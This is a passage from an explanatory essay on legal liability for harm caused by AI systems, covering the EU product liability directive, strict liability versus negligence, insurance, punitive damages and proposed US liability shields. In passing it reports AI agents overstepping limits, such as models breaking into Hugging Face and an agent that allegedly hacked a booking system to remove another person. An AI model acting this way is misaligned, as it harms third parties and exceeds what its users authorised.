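American judges had to decide whether a mushroom guide or a flight chart was a product, but the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that software, including AI systems, is a product, even if people only use it over the internet. Its developer counts as the manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the rules cover products that reach the market after that date. An older model can come under them if its developer changes it substantially.

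Only individuals can claim under the directive, though an insurer that has compensated a victim can take over the claim. Claimants can recover losses from death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and from damage to private property or data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. These limits exclude several cases discussed so far. Hugging Face and the bank that lent money on false accounts are both companies, and the bank lost only money. Jake Moffatt's loss, a missed discount, was also purely financial.

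A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, including some careless misuse, for example by children. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so the notices that helped the AI company in Hangzhou would count for less in a European injury case. Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, like Matthias's galloping robot dog, remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

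Strict liability is harder to apply to deliberate crime. If a chatbot in Europe helped someone plan a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge, the victims would have to show that the chatbot lacked the safety the public could expect. If they succeeded, the company could not reduce its payment by blaming the killer, because the directive does not let a manufacturer pay less when a third party's act also contributed to the harm. The main dispute would therefore be whether a chatbot that gives such answers is defective. In practice, that may be close to asking whether its developer took enough care, which would make strict liability similar to negligence.

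The directive also states that information is not a product. An app that identifies mushrooms from photographs is presumably covered, while an electronic mushroom guide is not. A chatbot's written answer is harder to classify, and courts will have to decide whether a dangerous mistake in it is bad information or a fault in the software.

Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works inside. The company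 can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A company can also escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence for some products. AI developers may find this defence attractive because so much about their models is poorly understood. But the defect itself must have been undiscoverable, so a developer whose own tests show that a model sometimes ignores its safeguards could hardly use the defence, even if it could not have predicted the particular accident.

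In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output, and businesses as well as individuals could have used the rule. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European bank like the one with the false accounts must therefore rely on its own country's ordinary law.

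### Dynamite, tigers and frontier AI

Gabriel Weil thinks OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, and he wants American courts to adopt a stricter rule for the most powerful AI systems. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* compares building them to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already imposes strict liability for such activities. Lawyers call them abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and create large risks for others even when done carefully.

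*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the main policy problem with frontier AI. A developer collects the profits from a new model while other people bear much of the risk, so it has a reason to take bigger risks than society would accept. If the developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused, it would have to weigh that harm against its profits, and it would have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of.

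Weil also thinks negligence misses the most important decision, which is whether to build a dangerous system at all. A truck driver might take a longer route to the shop because the view is nicer. He drives carefully, but every extra mile adds a small risk to pedestrians. If he hits one, a court deciding negligence will ask how he drove, not whether the view was worth the risk. Under strict liability, he would have to pay however carefully he drove, which gives him a reason to take the shorter route. Weil argues in a manuscript from July 2026 that frontier AI has the same problem. If nobody knows how to stop a model from behaving dangerously, a victim cannot name the precaution a careful developer would have taken.

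American courts may not accept the comparison with tigers. Ryan Calo, who expects any criminal case against OpenAI over Hugging Face to fail, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). He thinks negligence can still push companies to improve their testing, as it has in computer security.

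### The case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the most detailed defence of negligence. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also co-wrote the proposal for law-following AI, imagines a model that is very good at teaching people to code, and a student who uses those skills to steal cryptocurrency. If strict liability covered every misuse that a model made possible, the developer would have to compensate the victim because its model taught the thief to code. He expects almost every court to reject that result, much as courts would reject a claim against a lecturer who taught a dishonest accountant.

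His economic argument is that a developer does not receive all the benefits of its model. If a chatbot helps a doctor recognise a rare disease, most of the benefit goes to the patient. Strict liability would make the developer pay for all the harm while other people kept much of the benefit, so it might withhold useful features. If it had to pay whenever someone misused an answer about safe doses of a common medicine, it would probably train its model to refuse such questions, even though most people who ask want to avoid an overdose.

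Weil responds that governments should subsidise beneficial kinds of AI development separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the model answers, because the developer would still save money by refusing the question about doses, however large the subsidy. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would help, and no government could easily run one.

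Strict liability could apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that it is hard to say which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid without help seems to qualify, but one that finds flaws in complicated code is a less clear case, since defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. He thinks courts could draw such lines only by weighing risks and benefits, as they already do in negligence cases. His objection is persuasive for hacking but less so for pathogens, since few members of the public need to design them.

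He also disputes Weil's claim that negligence cannot reach the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that released a model it could not control could be negligent in the same way, and a jury might even punish it if the developer admitted that the danger was impossible to prevent. But a general-purpose model that is useful to millions of people is not too harmful for anyone to use, so a victim would need a less demanding test.

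Ramakrishnan proposes changing negligence law so that when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. Courts could treat behaviour as clearly flawed if it would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong for a human being. Similarly, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software.

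This would help Hugging Face if it sued, because it would not have to find out which precaution OpenAI had neglected. Courts would also have to recognise a duty to protect others from this kind of harm. Ramakrishnan thinks they could do so by borrowing from computer crime law. His proposal would help the defrauded bank less, because a model that produces convincing accounts on request has not clearly malfunctioned.

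### A harm too large to pay for

Neither strict liability nor negligence works well if the harm is larger than anyone can pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion in harm, which is an expected loss of $50 million. A precaution that costs $20 million and halves that chance saves $25 million on average, so it is worth taking.

But if the developer can pay only $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is $5 million, and the precaution saves it just $2.5 million. A developer that cares only about money will not take it. Even with $50 billion, the developer has the same reason to be careless as William Carlton's taxi companies, which were set up with hardly any money.

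Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a developer a better incentive. Under strict liability, the precaution helps the developer only by making the disaster less likely. Under negligence, it may also persuade a court that the developer was careful, and then the developer pays nothing even if the disaster happens. That doubles the saving in this example to $5 million, so the developer would buy a precaution costing $4 million, but not one costing $20 million.

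Ramakrishnan's own illustration has the same limit. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion that can spend either $10 million or $200 million on safety. The larger sum would reduce the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%, and he thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to spend it. But a 1% chance of losing $5 billion costs the developer only $50 million on average, so it would not spend another $190 million to avoid that loss.

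Compulsory insurance could give developers a stronger incentive to take precautions. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil discusses requiring it for anyone who trains or deploys advanced AI. If the developer in the example had to insure the $450 billion that it cannot pay itself, a fair premium would be $45 million without the precaution and $22.5 million with it. The precaution would then save the developer $25 million, including the $2.5 million it saves on the damages it can pay itself.

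| The developer's position under strict liability | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can pay the full $500 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| It can pay only $50 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| It can pay $50 billion and must insure the rest | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| It can pay $50 billion and faces a $4.5 billion penalty for each near miss | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

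Insurance has this effect only if the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution and charges less when it has. It must also be able to pay. In this example, the precaution is not worth buying unless the developer and its insurers can pay at least $400 billion between them. American nuclear operators have to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, but together these provide only about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would at least give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, since it would have to help pay for their disasters.

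Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Weil's more unusual idea, shown in the table's last row, is to award them when an AI system causes a small accident that could have been a disaster. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor incident of the same kind, with $10 million in damage, and the precaution halves that chance too. The minor incident is 100 times as likely as the disaster, so a court could make up for the $450 billion that the developer would never pay by adding a hundredth of it, $4.5 billion, to the damages for each minor incident. The developer can afford that amount, so the threat of having to pay it is credible.

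But $4.5 billion is 450 times the damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges this reluctance and notes that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. It argues for reform because compensation alone deters too little. The penalty would also depend on the estimated chance of disaster, and there is no good way to tell which estimate is right for something that has never happened. If a jury thought the chance was one in a million rather than one in 10,000, the penalty would fall to $45 million.

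Such penalties would also give companies a strong reason not to look for near misses. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins by reviewing its records, and it might have searched less thoroughly if each discovery could have cost it billions. Ramakrishnan thinks any liability has this effect to some degree. He suggests that legislators consider extra damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, and personal liability for directors who did not hire independent investigators before a catastrophe. Weil's scheme also depends on smaller accidents happening first. In a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that the scheme is unlikely to deter disasters that happen without them.

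Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough. A developer that already faces a ruinous claim may take more risks, because it has little left to lose and a successful new model might save it. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce dangers before harm occurs, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging. The example supports his change of mind, because a regulator could order the developer to take the $20 million precaution, however much the developer would have to pay after a disaster. But the regulator would have to know that the precaution existed, and developers are more likely to look for new ones if they also expect to pay for accidents.

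### Protecting developers from lawsuits

Some American politicians want to limit developers' liability. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would protect developers of very large models from liability for "critical harms", which kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed either by helping someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

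A developer would qualify for the shield if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had followed the protocol before release. The protocol would have to summarise how the developer tests for dangers and deals with them, but the bill sets no minimum standard for the tests. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that critics regard the bill as unusually permissive. The bill has not become law. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the legislature's page on *SB3444* (2026).

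Oddly, the bill would let victims sue a careless developer if its model helped someone kill or seriously injure 99 people with a chemical weapon, but not if the number were 100. It would not affect the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, because the attacker used guns and harmed fewer than 100 people.

The bargain has some merit, since the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the developer anyway. In the example above, society would give up only the $2.5 million incentive that already failed to work, and it would gain a published safety protocol. But legislators do not have to grant immunity to get that protocol. Another Illinois bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, simply requires large developers to undergo annual outside audits, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. The shield would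 also protect developers from claims for a few billion dollars, which the largest developers could pay.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) proposes a broader shield. It recommends that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The shield would not be limited to disasters and would require nothing from developers in return. Congress would have to pass a law for it to take effect. Several months after the framework was published, Axios still described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main federal law specifically about AI.

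It is unclear how far the shield would extend. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* notes that the proposal is worded as a limit on penalties. A fine is a penalty, but court-ordered compensation for a victim is not obviously one. On a narrow reading, the proposal would block Florida's plan to punish companies whose chatbots help criminals, but not a lawsuit by a victim's family. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility of much broader protection, like that of gun manufacturers. A 2005 federal law bars most civil lawsuits against them over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The White House would also let states keep enforcing general laws against developers, including laws to protect children and prevent fraud. A family's negligence claim relies on a general law but concerns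 a third party's crime, so both sides could cite the framework.

Part of the supporters' argument is about protecting innovation. The White House wants a single national standard, "not fifty discordant ones", because a model built in one state is used in all the others. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, worries that different liability rules in each state would slow innovation and disadvantage small developers. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law while the norms for AI are still forming. These are reasons for one clear rule, but Congress could just as well make that rule negligence.

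They can also appeal to the user's own choice. The fraudster decided to deceive the bank, and under Hart and Honoré's rule, responsibility normally goes back no further than such a decision. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that liability should attach to specific applications, not to the general models they are built on. The user's choice is a good reason not to treat every developer as an accomplice, but it does not excuse a developer's own carelessness. The decorator in *Stansbie v Troman* had to pay for a theft because he had a duty to guard against it. A full shield would protect even a developer that ignored repeated warnings about fraud. Ramakrishnan, who accepts that courts may need to limit claims over misuse, calls complete immunity indefensible.

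Republicans also disagree with each other about developers' liability. Two days before the White House published its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that differs from it on this point, according to the National Law Review. Her bill would give developers a legal duty to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users.

### Dividing the bill

Several parties may have contributed to the same harm. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Suppose the man had rented the agent from a small company that built it on a large developer's model. The man asked only for a place in the class, the small company decided what the agent could do online, and the developer trained the model used for the hack. California's AB 316 would stop all three from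 blaming the agent's autonomy, but it does not specify how they should share the cost.

It makes sense to start with what each of them could have done to prevent the harm. Lior thinks large AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, while companies that host or deploy a model should pay a share if their choices contributed. The developer could have trained its model not to break into computers, which would have protected everyone who deals with any agent built on it. The deployer could have limited the agent's access. The user could have done little if he had no reason to expect hacking, but he should pay if he saw what the agent was planning and let it continue.

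Liability can change if the deployer alters the model. In Ramakrishnan's example, a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed as a result. He would hold the university liable and not the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect the carelessness. Under the EU directive, a business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it takes on a manufacturer's liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), introduced a day after SB 3444, would hold a deployer liable as a developer if it made a material and substantial change.

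Shares of responsibility matter most when one party cannot pay. Suppose a court finds a criminal user 70% responsible for $1 million of damage and a careless developer 30% responsible, and the user has no money. If each owes only its own share, the victim receives $300,000. If the developer is liable for the whole sum, the victim receives $1 million and the developer can try to recover $700,000 from the user. The EU directive takes the second approach when several businesses are liable or when a third party's act contributed to the damage. This is hard on the developer, but otherwise an innocent victim would bear the unpaid part of the loss. Holding the developer liable for the whole sum is fair only if it was careless or its product was defective. Without that condition, a rich developer would pay for nearly every crime that anyone committed with its model.

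Public model weights make all of this harder, because anyone can train the refusals away and the developer can no longer ban a user or withdraw the copies. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. Software that a company gives away as part of its business is not exempt. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. But if a criminal runs a free model on his own computer, his victims may have nobody to sue except him.

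The Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation, has recommended the opposite approach, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*. Developers would be strictly liable for malicious use of weights that they publish or that thieves steal from them. Few developers would then publish a powerful model, and society would lose some benefits of open models. Outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works, and customers gain an alternative to a few large companies. Ramakrishnan adds that publishing a model with strong hacking skills may sometimes help defenders more than attackers.

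Negligence seems better suited to this choice, provided courts focus on the decision to publish. Because a developer cannot correct a mistake after publishing a model, it should have to take more care beforehand than a company that hosts its own model. At a minimum, it should test what the model can do without its safeguards and consider giving it to trusted defenders first. A developer that did this and found little danger should not have to pay for an unexpected crime years later, but one that skipped the tests should not be excused because a stranger removed the safeguards, which it should have expected. However, many people who publish models could not pay for a serious accident, and compulsory insurance would be expensive for them because an insurer could not limit its losses once the model was public.
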